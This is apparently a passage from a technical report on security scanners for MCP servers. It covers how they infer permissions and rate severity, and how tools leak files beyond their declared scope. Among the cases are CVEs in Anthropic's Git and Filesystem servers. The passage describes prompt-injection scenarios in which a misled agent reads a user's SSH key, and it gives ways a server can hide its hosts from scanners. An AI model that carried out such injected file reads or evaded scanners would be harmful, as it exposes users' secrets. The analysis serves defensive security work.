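Kraishan also checked 42 of the scanner's findings by hand from each of seven classes. Of the sampled findings, 93% were correct for dependencies without a fixed version, but only 24% for over-broad scopes and 17% for command injections. A missing version number is visible in a single line, while detecting a command injection requires determining whether a piece of text ever reaches a shell, which may depend on code in another file. Correcting for these errors reduced the share of servers with an over-broad scope from 0.88% (127 servers) to 0.21% (about 30).

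These figures are for detecting flaws, which is harder than listing permissions. If a server safely runs a fixed program, a scanner would be wrong to report command injection but right to list an exec permission. Permission lists are therefore probably more accurate than the 17% suggests, but Kraishan didn't measure this.

Even data-flow analysis produces many false alarms. Hou and colleagues built a scanner called MCP-BiFlow, ran it on 15,452 servers and reviewed 549 groups of possible flaws. They rejected 216 in the first review, 122 of them because the user's input didn't control where a request went. In another 53, the target was fixed or came from the server's settings, and in 21 the code's own checks made a shell command safe. A stricter second review confirmed 118 flaws.

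Scanners that work from descriptions can flag a powerful tool whose code is safe, because its description looks dangerous. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4 judging the descriptions. It flagged 35 of 130 servers with known flaws and 32 of 130 that experts considered free of such flaws, so a flag did almost nothing to distinguish the two groups. The researchers attribute the misses to flaws inside the code that descriptions don't reveal. In a smaller test by AppSec Santa, the same scanner flagged 10 of 33 servers, often for doing what they were meant to do.

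A scanner can still make these errors when it compares descriptions with code. Cisco's scanner made that comparison in tests by Zha and colleagues and raised two false alarms, one about a harmless use of an API key and the other about code that wasn't part of any tool an agent could call.

### What scanners miss

A scanner that looks for web addresses in the code can miss an address that the server assembles while running. The fake Google Maps server, for example, stored its real destination as a list of character codes. If the scanner recognizes the function that makes the request, it can still report network access to any host, but that doesn't tell the user where the data goes.

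A scanner can also extract the wrong host. In the address `https://summaries.example.com@attacker.example/`, everything between the slashes and the `@` is a user name, and the request goes to `attacker.example`. The pattern in the mcp-scan specification would extract `summaries.example.com`, so the server would appear to match the narrow manifest while contacting another host.

Scanners also often miss access that happens inside libraries. In the specification's example, one function sends the user's text to OpenAI through OpenAI's own library. The scanner has a rule for this library, so it reports the use of a language model, but it doesn't add OpenAI's address to the list of network hosts. If the scanner doesn't recognize a library, it might report nothing. Li, Li and colleagues skipped third-party code, and Shi and colleagues followed calls only through a project's own functions, to a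 depth of three. Such limits keep a scan manageable, but they exclude much of the code that a server runs.

Hou and colleagues collected 32 confirmed flaws in MCP servers and ran five scanners on them. The results show how much the choice of method matters.

| Scanner | Flaws found (of 32) |
|---|---|
| CodeQL | 1 |
| Semgrep | 8 |
| Snyk Code | 10 |
| MCPScan | 11 |
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 |

CodeQL's default rules don't treat an MCP tool's arguments as outside input. Semgrep could find a flaw contained in one function but couldn't follow data through other functions. MCPScan, which Ant Group designed for MCP, did only slightly better than Snyk Code, though some of the flaws were kinds that MCPScan doesn't check for. The researchers built MCP-BiFlow themselves. The test included no safe servers, so the results don't show how often each scanner raises false alarms.

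The number of problems a scanner misses is much harder to estimate among servers nobody has examined. Kraishan inspected 120 files without findings and found a real problem in two of them, or 1.7%. The full scan covered 248,817 files, so if the sample was typical, the scanner missed a problem in about 4,000 files, which is close to the 4,719 findings it reported. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,200 to over 14,000.

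### Static and sandbox tests of mcp-sec-audit

Besides its text search, mcp-sec-audit can run a server in a Docker container and send its tools hostile inputs, such as shell commands and paths outside the expected folder. A monitor in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, records which programs the server starts, which files it uses and which connections it opens. The scanner converts this record into a list of capabilities. This method can detect access whatever language the server is written in.

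Huang, Huang and Milani Fard tested both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The sandbox run detected capabilities in all nine, while the static scan detected them in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript ones. The static part of mcp-sec-audit doesn't support JavaScript, so this result doesn't show that JavaScript is harder to scan. The static scan still gave all seven JavaScript servers a score of zero, which a user could easily mistake for a clean result.

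The sandbox result is also weaker than it looks. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same score even though their flaws ranged from hidden instructions to outdated packages. The monitor may have recorded activity that these servers had in common, such as reading files at startup, rather than anything related to their flaws. The test included no safe servers for comparison.

The static scan also processed 491 samples from *MCPTox* (2025), a collection of attacks that place malicious instructions in tool descriptions. It detected something in 367 samples, or 74.7%. According to the paper, the other 124 had no "explicit capability indicators", and the detection rate was 100% for samples that had them.

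That 100% figure appears to be circular. The scanner looks for indicators, and the 367 detected samples and the 124 without indicators add up to exactly 491, so the samples with indicators are the same ones the scanner detected. Testing the claim would require labeling the indicators independently before running the scanner, and the paper describes no such step.

The 74.7% doesn't measure how well the scanner infers permissions either. If a poisoned description tells an agent to write a file, the scanner may report file writing even though the tool's own code never writes one. Of the 663 detections, 283 were signs of an attack, such as prompt injection, rather than kinds of access. All the samples were malicious, so a scanner that flagged every description would have scored 100%.

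Running a server can reveal a host name computed at run time or a file that a library opens, but only if the test triggers that code. A server may need a valid account before it does anything, or wait until a certain date to contact an attacker. Static analysis can examine code that never runs during a test, so some tools combine both methods. MCP-FSD, from Huang, Tang and colleagues, screens the source code for suspicious file access, then runs the server to check what it found.

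## How scanners turn permissions into severity ratings

Many scanners rate the severity of the permissions they find, either as a level such as "high" or as a number. The mcp-scan specification gives its rules and formula in full, so anyone can calculate a rating by hand and see how it changes when a server's access changes.

### The mcp-scan levels and score

mcp-scan gives each of its eight categories a base level, a condition that makes it critical, and a weight that goes into a score.

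| Category | Base level | Critical if | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exec | Critical | Always | 10 |
| Eval | Critical | Always | 10 |
| Secrets | Critical | The code exposes them | 8 |
| Filesystem | High | The server writes or deletes in system folders | 6 |
| Network | High | The server can contact any host | 5 |
| Database | High | The server can change data | 5 |
| Language model services | Medium | The server uses several providers | 3 |
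| Environment variables | Low to medium | The variables are sensitive | 2 |

The filesystem condition doesn't cover reading, so a server that can read every file on the disk is rated only high. Taken literally, the table rates a server that can use models from two companies higher than that. But the specification's own example rates a second model provider as medium.

If the server has a manifest, mcp-scan also applies escalation rules to the differences between the manifest and the code. The overall level is the highest that any of these rules produces:

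- Undeclared exec or eval is critical.
- Undeclared access to secrets that the code exposes is critical.
- Undeclared file deletion is critical.
- Undeclared network access to any host is high.
- Several undeclared permissions raise the level by one.
- A result with only overdeclared permissions is low.

The table and the rules give different ratings for access to any host, critical in one and high in the other. The rule for several undeclared permissions also has no defined starting level. If it starts from the base level, a server with undisclosed access to two hosts with fixed names is rated critical, while a server with undisclosed access to every host on the internet is rated high.

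The score is separate from the levels. For each permission, mcp-scan multiplies the category's weight by a factor for confidence, which is 1.0 for high, 0.7 for medium and 0.4 for low, and then adds up the results:

```
score = sum of (category weight × number of permissions × confidence factor)
```

The specification sets no maximum score and no cut-offs for converting scores into levels, so a score of 20 means little except in comparison with another server's score.

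### Scoring two versions of one server

The score uses inferred permissions. To compare the narrow and broad versions of `notes-digest`, suppose that each version's code uses every permission its manifest lists and that the scanner infers them all with high confidence.

The narrow version reads one folder, contacts one host and reads one environment variable, so it scores 6 + 5 + 2 = 13. The broad version can run any command, read and write any file, contact any host and read the same variable, so it scores 10 + (2 × 6) + 5 + 2 = 29.

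That looks reasonable at first, but all 16 extra points come from command execution and file writing. The wildcards add nothing, as a few more versions of the server make clear:

| Version of `notes-digest` | Score |
|---|---|
| Reads one folder, contacts one host (narrow) | 13 |
| Reads any file, contacts any host | 13 |
| Reads one folder, contacts one host, runs `grep` | 23 |
| Reads one folder, contacts four named hosts | 28 |
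| Runs any command, reads and writes any file, contacts any host (broad) | 29 |

A version that lets Ana choose among four named summary services scores only one point lower than a version that can do almost anything her account can do. The formula counts entries and treats a wildcard as one entry, so with network access alone, one wildcard host scores 5 and ten named hosts score 50.

This could even reward worse code. If an author replaces ten fixed addresses with one variable, the scanner can't extract the host names and records a single asterisk. The score falls by 45 points, even though the server can now reach every host.

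mcp-scan's scoring of commands has the same problem. The tool records whether a command is on its list of dangerous ones, such as `rm`, and whether the server has an unrestricted shell, but neither affects the score. A server that only runs `ls` gets 10 points for exec, the same as one that runs any command the agent requests.

The confidence factor mixes up how harmful the access is with how certain the detection is. If the scanner infers a command call only from a name, the call scores 10 × 0.4 = 4, less than an obvious request to one harmless website. An author who deliberately hides a call can therefore get a lower score, which is the wrong result.

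### Dangerous access and undisclosed access

The score does not depend on the manifest, but the escalation rules apply only where the code differs from it. In one of the specification's examples, a manifest declares the commands `ls` and `cat` and the use of OpenAI's models. The code never runs `cat`, but it runs `rm`, which deletes files, and it also uses Anthropic's models. The undeclared `rm` makes the overall level critical, and mcp-scan recommends that the author declare the command or remove the code that runs it.

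If the author takes the easier option and adds both `rm` and Anthropic to the manifest, the only remaining difference is the unused `cat`. The level then drops from critical to low, although the server still deletes the same files.

Likewise, if an asterisk matches any value, the version of `notes-digest` that runs `grep` is rated critical with the narrow manifest but low with the broad one.

How much harm a server's access could do is a separate question from whether its author disclosed that access, and the two call for different responses. A user has reason to ask the author about an undisclosed `grep`, and to confine or avoid a server with an unrestricted shell even if the shell is fully disclosed. mcp-scan has the information to report both harm and disclosure, for example as "critical access, fully declared", but it bases its overall level only on how the access compares with the manifest.

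### How other scanners rate the same access

mcp-sec-audit, from Huang and colleagues, also adds up weighted capabilities and its confidence in them. It gives the total on a scale of 100 and converts it to one of four levels. The researchers' test tool could run commands, use files and contact the network, and it scored 42.5, or medium. Under mcp-scan's base levels, the command execution alone would make it critical.

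In mcp-sec-audit's sandbox runs, five of the seven JavaScript servers scored 60.7. The highest score, 65.3, went to a server that lets an attacker run arbitrary code. A server whose flaw was outdated packages scored less than five points lower, so the scores are little help in deciding which server to examine first.

mcp-scanner, the open-source tool that looks for keywords in tool contracts, rates broad permissions as high or medium. It reserves critical for malicious instructions in descriptions and for remote servers without authentication. A tool with an unrestricted shell therefore can't be critical on that ground alone.

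mcpscan mostly rates flaws and user settings, not kinds of access. It treats command execution as high or critical when the code uses risky forms, such as a shell command that includes the agent's input. A setting that lets Claude Code run any shell command is also high or critical, while permission to fetch pages from any domain is medium or high.

For `notes-digest` with its search tool, mcpscan and mcp-scan would probably direct a reviewer to different lines. mcp-scan's most severe finding is the `grep` call, which passes its arguments separately and doesn't use a shell. mcpscan's rules don't cover that call, but they do cover file reads with a path built from the agent's input, and an agent could read Ana's SSH key through the line that does this. mcpscan rates such reads medium or high, which is lower than mcp-scan's rating for the less dangerous `grep` call.

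Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security* describes a commercial product that scores servers on five risk indexes, each from 0 to 1,000. One index, "destructive capability", covers running system commands, changing shared infrastructure and moving money. Two others cover tools that retrieve private data and tools that bring in untrusted content, and the last two cover manipulative or hidden instructions in tool descriptions. No index covers tools that send data out, although an attacker needs such a tool to steal data.

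Snyk's overall score for a server also includes its popularity, who maintains it, the reputation of the URLs it connects to and whether it is an official server. Two servers with identical permissions can therefore get different scores. Including these factors makes sense for estimating whether a server is malicious, but much less sense for estimating the risk of prompt injection. The attack Willison describes worked through GitHub's official server.

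An earlier version of Snyk's scanner rated combinations of tools. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines "toxic flows", in which an attacker combines tools that are harmless individually. A data leak flow needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta. A destructive flow needs only a source of untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, so it covers attacks that the trifecta leaves out. The scanner found these flows with AI classifiers that labeled tools as destructive, sensitive or public, according to Snyk Labs' *Cursor Jira MCP Vulnerability Explained*. It therefore warned about a file reader only if the agent also had the other tools an attacker would need.

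When Cisco released its scanner, it listed over-privileged tools among the main risks of MCP, with filesystem, network and system calls as examples. But the part of the scanner that reads source code looks for mismatches between what a tool's documentation claims and what its code does. It uses a language model to compare them because, Cisco argues, rule-based scanners can't tell whether a file access is "a threat or a feature". This check flags a tool that claims to check email addresses but sends the user's address book to an outside server, while a terminal tool with an accurate description passes.

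Cisco's other engines, which don't need the source code, can produce a different result. Cisco's *MCP Scanner*, the project's package page, includes sample output in which three engines rate a tool called `execute_system_command` as high. One lists "system access" among its reasons. The others mention prompt injection and a general security violation, so the rating may not come from command execution alone.

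OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, has an MCP Top 10 in beta. The entry closest to broad permissions, *MCP02:2025*, covers "scope creep", in which an agent or tool starts with narrow permissions and gains more over time. It lists warning signs and remedies but no severity levels. A server that could run any command from its first release doesn't fit this description, yet mcpscan files its findings about wildcard settings under this entry. The definition in Shen and colleagues' catalogue of threats fits such a server better because it covers any tool that requests more access than it needs.

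| Scheme | Scale | Running commands | Effect of a wildcard | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-scan | Four levels and an open-ended score | Critical | Raises the level for network access, but not the score | Undeclared access raises the overall level |
| mcp-sec-audit | 0 to 100, four levels | Adds to the score | None described | None described |
| mcp-scanner | Info to critical | High or medium | Phrases such as "any host" trigger a finding | None for permissions |
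| mcpscan | Info to critical | High or critical for risky calls | Medium to critical for user settings | Missing or false annotations are medium or high |
| Snyk | 0 to 1,000 on each index | Counts as a destructive capability | None described | None described |
| Cisco | Severity levels | High in sample output | None described | The main test when source code is available |
| OWASP | None | No rating | Advises narrow scopes | Advises documenting intended actions |

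"High" therefore has no common meaning across these scanners. An organization that switches scanners can't keep its old threshold, and a directory that displays a rating needs to name the scanner that produced it.

### The case against rating capabilities

A terminal tool has to run commands, so its users learn nothing new from a critical rating for exec. Flagging network access does little to distinguish popular servers from one another, since Bühler and colleagues found that 83.1% of them needed it. Because mcp-scan rates network access high or above, at most 17% of those servers could get a lower rating.

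A rating like this also gives developers nothing to fix. Fixing a command injection flaw removes the finding, but a terminal server is still rated critical however carefully its author writes it. People who see the same warning on every useful server may stop paying attention to it, much as the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

The argument for capability ratings is that severity should reflect the harm an attacker could do if the agent is misled, and a legitimate need for access doesn't reduce that harm. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* makes this point about the lethal trifecta, which exposes the environment even if each tool was added for a good reason. An injected command can delete the same files through a terminal server whether a developer uses it every day or nobody needs it.

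*Reins MCP Server* (amcdonnell-dot, 2026), a small open-source tool, applies this idea to the permissions users give Claude Code when they click "always allow". It estimates what would happen if a prompt-injected agent used a permission with no human to stop it. It multiplies the permission's severity by its breadth and its reach, so a tight limit can greatly reduce the score of a dangerous permission, which is impossible in mcp-scan's formula. Reins doesn't examine the code of MCP servers, but a scanner could use the same calculation for paths and hosts in a manifest.

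A capability rating helps a user decide how tightly to confine a server and which other servers to keep away from it. It is poor evidence that the author did something wrong, and on its own it is a poor reason to reject a server. A mismatch between the server's code and its stated purpose is more informative for that decision, although an honest description doesn't prevent prompt injection.

### Using ratings to block changes and installations

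Developers often run automated checks on each proposed code change, and a failed check can block the change. A scanner can be one of these checks, reporting failure when a severity rating is too high. Small differences in how the scanner counts can then affect whether a change is blocked.

mcp-scan's recommended checks reject a server that has an unrestricted shell or at least three high-risk permissions. Going by the base levels, the narrow version of `notes-digest` has two such permissions, one for files and one for the network, so it passes. A version that can read any file and contact any host also has two and passes. If the narrow version could also save summaries to one folder, it would have three and fail.

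The specification is also inconsistent about this count. In one example, a server can read any file, write to a temporary folder and delete any folder it receives as an argument. All three are filesystem permissions, which start at a high severity rating, but the example's high-risk count is one. With that count, a server that can delete any folder would pass.

The specification also includes a sample policy that allows filesystem, network and language model access, denies exec and eval, and sets the maximum risk level at medium. If that maximum refers to base levels, the policy blocks two of the three categories it lists as allowed. If it refers to the comparison with the manifest, a server with access to every file and host can pass by declaring that access.

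Huang and colleagues suggest failing a build when mcp-sec-audit rates it critical. No result in their paper reached that level, so the check would have passed their test tool, all nine deliberately vulnerable servers and all 491 malicious samples from MCPTox, 92.3% of which mcp-sec-audit rated low. Lowering the threshold to high wouldn't help, because the check uses only the static scan, whose highest reported score was 49.05, a medium rating. A medium threshold would have blocked only one of the nine vulnerable servers.

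By default, mcpscan reports failure for any finding rated low or above, and users can raise this threshold. Setting it to high would reduce interruptions, but it could let through a file-reading flaw like the one in `notes-digest`, which mcpscan may rate as medium.

Snyk's free scanner also has an option for automated checks. TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, a directory entry that reproduces the scanner's instructions, includes Snyk's warning that risk names and scores may change without notice and its advice against building production workflows that depend on them. Snyk describes its paid integration as stable.

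To scan a local server automatically, Snyk's free scanner has to start it without asking anyone, using the option `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers`. A malicious package could then run on the build machine, which may hold the keys for publishing the company's software. Cisco's scanner can avoid this by reading a saved list of tools, although somebody has to run the server to create the list. Snyk's paid product assesses local servers from a catalogue without starting them, but it doesn't score servers that aren't in the catalogue yet.

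Other checks run before installation. CallLint reads the client's settings file and returns SAFE, REVIEW, BLOCK or UNKNOWN. According to its documentation, SAFE means only that it observed no blockers, not that the server will behave safely. DefenseClaw, the security tool described in Cisco's *MCP scanner*, checks a server's network destinations against the organization's list of permitted ones. This is more useful than a general rating for network access because only servers that contact unapproved services fail.

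### What a sensible threshold would need

A threshold could apply to increases in access instead of total access. A person would approve a server's permissions once, based on its job, and the check would block later changes that add permissions. A terminal server could then keep its shell without failing every check, while a weather server that started running commands would need a new review. OWASP similarly advises alerting on permission increases and requiring a documented justification and approval for each one.

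DefenseClaw saves a server's list of tools at approval and reports any that are new, missing or different. That comparison wouldn't reveal a server that began running commands behind an unchanged tool definition. To catch that, a scanner also has to compare what the code can do.

The check also has to account for some permissions being broader than others. Replacing ten named hosts with a wildcard broadens access, even though the mcp-scan score falls from 50 to 5. The reverse change should pass without a review if the organization trusts the ten hosts.

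A missing result shouldn't count as a pass. A check that looks only for high scores would approve the seven vulnerable JavaScript servers that mcp-sec-audit's static scan couldn't read. CallLint handles this better with its UNKNOWN verdict. An organization might allow a server with that verdict after a manual review, or only in a sandbox.

Choosing a numerical cut-off requires evidence about safe servers as well as dangerous ones. Huang and colleagues' tests of mcp-sec-audit included no safe servers, so they can't show how many a given cut-off would block. Kraishan measured 24% accuracy for findings of over-broad scopes, so a check that blocked on every such finding would be wrong about three times out of four.

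With a check like this, an organization could approve the narrow version of `notes-digest`, which can access one folder, one host and one environment variable. The check would then stop the change that added `search_notes`, because that change introduces a command. A reviewer could accept `grep`, or ask the author to search the files with library functions so that the server doesn't need exec.

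## Tools that reach files beyond their declared purpose

Even the narrow version of `notes-digest`, which an organization has approved for one folder, can return Ana's SSH key, because `read_notes` doesn't check the path it receives. Huang, Tang and colleagues call this kind of flaw "filesystem capability laundering", in which an attacker gets sensitive files through a tool whose stated purpose doesn't require opening them.

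In this scenario, the server's author is honest, and the attacker uses prompt injection to choose the path. Huang and colleagues focus on attacks in which the tool's response includes the file's contents, putting them in the model's context. The attacker still needs a way to get the contents off the computer. The study also assumes that the agent makes the call, so it doesn't measure how often the injection would succeed.

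### The definition

Let *t* be a tool and *a* the arguments of one call. *E*(*t*, *a*) is the set of effects that the call has on the filesystem. Each effect is a file paired with either "read" or "write". An attacker can steer the agent towards some range of arguments, and Reach(*t*) collects the effects of all of them:

```
Reach(t) = union of E(t, a) over all arguments a that an attacker can steer
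```

The other half of the definition is the boundary, *B*(*t*; *d*). This is the file access that the tool's contract and its deployment, *d*, justify. The deployment includes the server's version, its start-up settings, the folder the user means it to work in and the files that are there at the start. A tool is at fault when its reach doesn't fit inside its boundary:

```
Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d)
```

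`read_notes` should read only files in the notes folder (its boundary), but it can read any file that Ana's account can open (its reach). A working path check would limit its reach to the notes folder and remove the fault. A general file manager could have the same reach without being at fault if Ana deliberately gave it access to her whole disk, because its boundary would be wider.

A single argument proves a tool is faulty if it makes the tool read a file outside the boundary and return the file's contents word for word. Huang and colleagues call such an argument a disclosure witness. Proving that a tool has no fault is much harder, because it means ruling out every argument an attacker could supply.

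The files a tool can reach depend only on its code and the account it runs under, but which files it was meant to reach is partly a matter of judgment. Huang and colleagues treat start-up settings, documented workspace folders and path checks in the code as strong evidence of what the author or user intended. A storage folder written into the code is weaker evidence, and a tool's name is weaker still. For example, `read_build_log` could be meant for one project's log or for any log on the computer.

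A tool's description is seldom enough to determine whether its file access exceeds its declared purpose. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, 65% of the 1,856 tool descriptions gave only the tool's basic function. Another 28% added practical constraints, such as required input, but no security limits.

### How MCP-FSD infers the boundary

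MCP-FSD, the system Huang and colleagues built, first uses a language model to find the code behind each tool and see whether it checks the paths it receives. For dynamic testing, it selects tools that take a path, could plausibly return a file's contents and run locally over stdio. It then estimates each tool's boundary in five steps:

1. It collects the folders named in the server's start-up settings and environment variables.
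2. It finds the arguments in the tool's schema that hold paths.
3. It lists the paths that appear in the tool's code, and whether the code reads or writes them.
4. A language model drafts a policy from the settings, the path arguments and the tool's description. If the draft leaves out a path from step 3, MCP-FSD adds it.
5. It divides the policy into paths the tool may read and write and paths it may only read.

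The code being checked therefore affects the policy it is checked against. The addition in step 4 is meant to let the server start and find its libraries. But if MCP-FSD follows the published algorithm literally, it will also add a credentials file to a tool's policy when the tool always reads that same file. Such a tool falls outside the definition anyway because no attacker controls the path, but its user would probably still want to know.

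Huang and colleagues did not measure how accurate the inferred boundaries are. MCP-FSD can report legitimate access as a violation if a boundary is too narrow, and miss real violations if it is too wide. Measuring accuracy would require experts to independently write boundaries for a sample of tools, which the researchers leave to future work.

Two of the system's classifiers were checked against about 300 hand-labeled examples each. The classifier for tools with too much reach had a precision of 99.5% and a recall of 97.1%. The classifier for path checks that an attacker could get around had a precision of 95.3% and a recall of 99.3%. These are good results for classifying code, but they don't show that the paths in a policy are the right ones.

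### Three tests for each candidate

To test a tool, MCP-FSD puts a file of fake credentials outside the inferred boundary and a harmless file inside it. A language model tries different forms of the argument until the tool returns the credentials or the attempts run out. If an attack works, MCP-FSD uses it in two of three tests.

| Test | Call | Sandbox | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attack | Off | The response contains the fake credentials |
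| 2 | Normal use | On | The call succeeds and the sandbox blocks nothing |
| 3 | The same attack | On | The response doesn't contain the credentials |

The first test shows that the attack works on an ordinary computer. The second catches policies so strict that the tool stops working, and the third checks that the policy blocks the attack. An empty response passes the third test, even if the operating system doesn't report blocking anything.

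MCP-FSD's three tests can confirm a flaw that doesn't exist if the inferred boundary is wrong. Suppose Ana keeps notes in two folders and wants the agent to read both, but the inferred policy covers only one. MCP-FSD could put the fake credentials in the second folder. The tool would return them in the first test, read a note from the first folder in the second test, and fail to reach the credentials in the third. MCP-FSD would then confirm a flaw even though the tool was doing what Ana wanted.

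This concern is weaker when the exposed file is something like an SSH key, which few tools have any reason to return. The tests are also much stronger evidence than a static finding, because they show that a specific call returns a specific file.

### What each number counts

The study's figures use several different units, so dividing one by another can be misleading.

| Stage | Number | Unit |
|---|---|---|
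| Catalogued from nine registries | 21,097 | Server listings |
| Selected for a local start | 7,222 | Open-source servers |
| Triaged | 4,806 | Servers that started and listed their tools |
| File access but no filesystem label | 787 | Servers |
| Static findings | 10,304 | Places in the code of 2,818 servers |
| Confirmed by the three tests | 150 | Pairs of a tool and a policy |
| Disclosed | 13 | Reports, which can each cover several tools |

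A language model assigned each server to one or more of twelve categories, such as file management or code development, and also flagged signs of file access. In total, 787 servers, or 16.4% of those triaged, had at least one such flag but no filesystem label.

This 16.4% is a screening signal, not a rate of flaws. A memory server that saves its data to disk would count towards it, even if its documentation says so and its code accesses nothing else. `notes-digest` would also count if the model classed it as a knowledge tool, and fixing its path check wouldn't change that. But the 1,345 servers with a filesystem label can't be among the 787, however serious their flaws. Huang and colleagues had no independent labels to check this step against, so even its accuracy as a screen is unknown.

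Each of the 10,304 static findings is a place in the code that may need a fix. If ten tools share one faulty function, it can count as a single finding. About 36% of the findings are places where a path check is missing, and 62% are places where an attacker might get around an existing check. Some findings in the second group involve web addresses and can't reveal a local file.

The mix differed among the 150 confirmed instances, where only 38 attacks (25%) had to get past an explicit check. Flaws in existing checks may be harder to exploit than the static results suggest, though how the researchers chose candidates could also explain the difference. A plain path was enough in 144 of the 150 cases, while the other six tools needed the path inside a valid file, such as a Word document.

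The 150 can't be converted into a rate either, because the researchers don't report how many candidates they tested. The same servers could have considerably more real flaws, since the main test depends on a file's contents appearing in the response and can miss a tool that damages files without returning their contents. In a separate case study of the mcp-architect server, the researchers used a project identifier to write a file outside the server's storage folder. MCP-FSD also doesn't search for chains of tools, unlike the SCAN-MCP scanner from Zha and colleagues.

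The sample is also narrow. One directory, PulseMCP, supplied 84% of the servers that started, and almost all of the servers studied were written for Python or Node.js.

Eleven of the 13 disclosures cited evidence in the source code or configuration, such as a path check or a storage folder. The other two relied on what the tool's contract implied, so a maintainer could more easily dispute them. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 13 include two flaws in Anthropic's Git server that have CVE numbers, which are identifiers in the public catalogue of known security flaws.

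### Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic's `mcp-server-git` lets an agent use Git, a program that records versions of files in a folder called a repository. The server is one of MCP's reference implementations, which other developers may copy.

The first of the two flaws, CVE-2025-68143, was in `git_init`, a tool that creates a repository. *CVE-2025-68143 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, explains that the tool accepted any location the server process could access. Creating a repository doesn't reveal anything by itself, but it makes the folder available to the server's other Git tools, some of which return file contents. An attacker could therefore turn the folder that holds a user's SSH keys into a repository and have the agent read the keys.

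The server has to check the location before it creates a repository. Once the folder is a repository, later calls would pass a check because they stay inside the repository they name. The maintainers chose a simpler fix and removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25, because the server was meant to work only with existing repositories.

Anthropic did not immediately agree that this was a flaw. According to the timeline in Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, the security company reported it on 24 June 2025, and the report was marked "informative" the next day. Anthropic reopened the report a month later, after Cyata had sent evidence of more serious attacks, and accepted it in September. If a server's own maintainers can change their minds about what counts as a flaw, a language model that infers boundaries from documentation will sometimes get them wrong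 too.

Cyata's first report also covered the `--repository` option, which users could set at startup to limit the server to one repository. The server didn't compare the path in each later call with the permitted path, so an agent could use any other repository the process could access. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) records the fix in version 2025.12.18, which resolves both paths to their real locations and checks that the requested one is inside the permitted one.

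That check didn't cover every path the agent could supply. The `git_add` tool takes a repository and a list of files to stage, or include in the next recorded version. Neither the server nor GitPython, the library it used for staging, checked that each file was inside the repository. A relative path that led out of the repository could make GitPython copy an outside file into Git's storage. The agent could then read it by viewing the staged changes, or send it to another computer by committing and pushing it.

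The maintainers fixed this second flaw, CVE-2026-27735, in version 2026.1.14 by passing the operation to Git's own command-line program, which rejects files outside the repository. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2630* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists 2025.12.18 among the affected versions. Users who had updated to that version to get the working `--repository` check were still exposed, because the check applied to the repository path and not to the list of files.

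Huang and colleagues ran their three tests on the old version of `git_add`, staging a file and then requesting the staged changes. Without the sandbox, the attack returned the fake credentials. With it, the attack failed and normal staging still worked. They have only a static finding for `git_init`, and they weren't the first to report that flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1621* (2026) credits Yarden Porat with the disclosure and credits the fix to a contributor whom Huang and colleagues identify as a co-author.

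GitHub rated both flaws medium severity, scoring `git_init` 6.5 and `git_add` 6.4 out of 10, according to their NVD entries. NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail* (2026) dates the `git_add` entry to February 2026, about a month after the fixed version came out.

### A narrow path that failed in code

Anthropic's Filesystem server takes a list of allowed folders, much like the filesystem entry in a manifest. Until mid-2025, it allowed any path whose text began with the path of an allowed folder, so if Ana allowed `/home/ana/project/notes`, the server would also open files in `/home/ana/project/notes-private`.

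Embrace The Red's security blog post *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes how its author found the flaw, CVE-2025-53110, by reading the public source code. The author reported it on 1 June 2025, but another researcher, Elad Beber, had already done so. Anthropic fixed it while rewriting much of the server to support roots. GitHub rated its severity 7.3 (high), according to NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025).

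In this example, Ana chose a narrow folder and set it correctly by following the server's documentation. A scanner that compared a manifest with her settings would find the same folder in both. To find the problem, it would have to examine how the code compares two paths.

A safer check compares whole folder names, so it treats `notes` and `notes-private` as different folders. It also has to account for symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that point to a file or folder elsewhere. A link inside the notes folder can lead to a private key even though its own path looks harmless. The Filesystem server had a separate flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-53109. Resolving the link before the check helps, but an attacker may be able to change the link after the check but before the server opens the file. Huang and colleagues therefore advise developers to handle links when the server opens the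 file. They also suggest adding a path check to MCP's developer toolkits, since the TypeScript toolkit has none and developers have to write their own.

Fixes for such flaws don't always work the first time. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* examined 53 known flaws in 45 MCP servers, including 27 command injections and nine flaws in which a crafted path led outside the intended folder. The researchers could assess fixes for 41 of the flaws, and four of those were still exploitable afterwards. Fixes took 37 days on average.

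### When the description doesn't match the code

A description of `git_add` as a tool that stages files would have been accurate, and the flaw would still have been there. Other studies examine a more basic problem, in which the description itself is wrong or incomplete. Shi and colleagues, who compared descriptions with code in 2,214 Python servers, call this description-code inconsistency and named their detector DCIChecker. They define it with two conditions, either of which is enough:

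```
Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act   or   Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim
```

Φ stands for what the tool does and Ψ for its side effects, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. A tool is inconsistent if its claimed and actual functions differ, or if it has a side effect that its description leaves out. The second condition resembles the condition for capability laundering, but it compares the code only with the author's description, while capability laundering also takes into account the deployment, including the folder the user chose.

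Inaccurate descriptions and file exposure can occur separately. Shi and colleagues found a tool described as a weather service whose code looked up exchange rates but didn't expose any files.

Other mismatches affect permissions directly. One tool was described as converting a local PDF to text, which implies only reading files, but it uploaded the document to an outside service. Another was supposed to repeat a message but added a secret key from the server's environment to its reply. A third was described as saving code to a file but also changed the file's permissions.

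About 8% of the servers in the sample (183) had 60% of the inconsistent tools. Another 2,170 tools had no description. Shi and colleagues suspect that some developers leave out the code comment because they don't realize the Python toolkit can use it as the tool's description.

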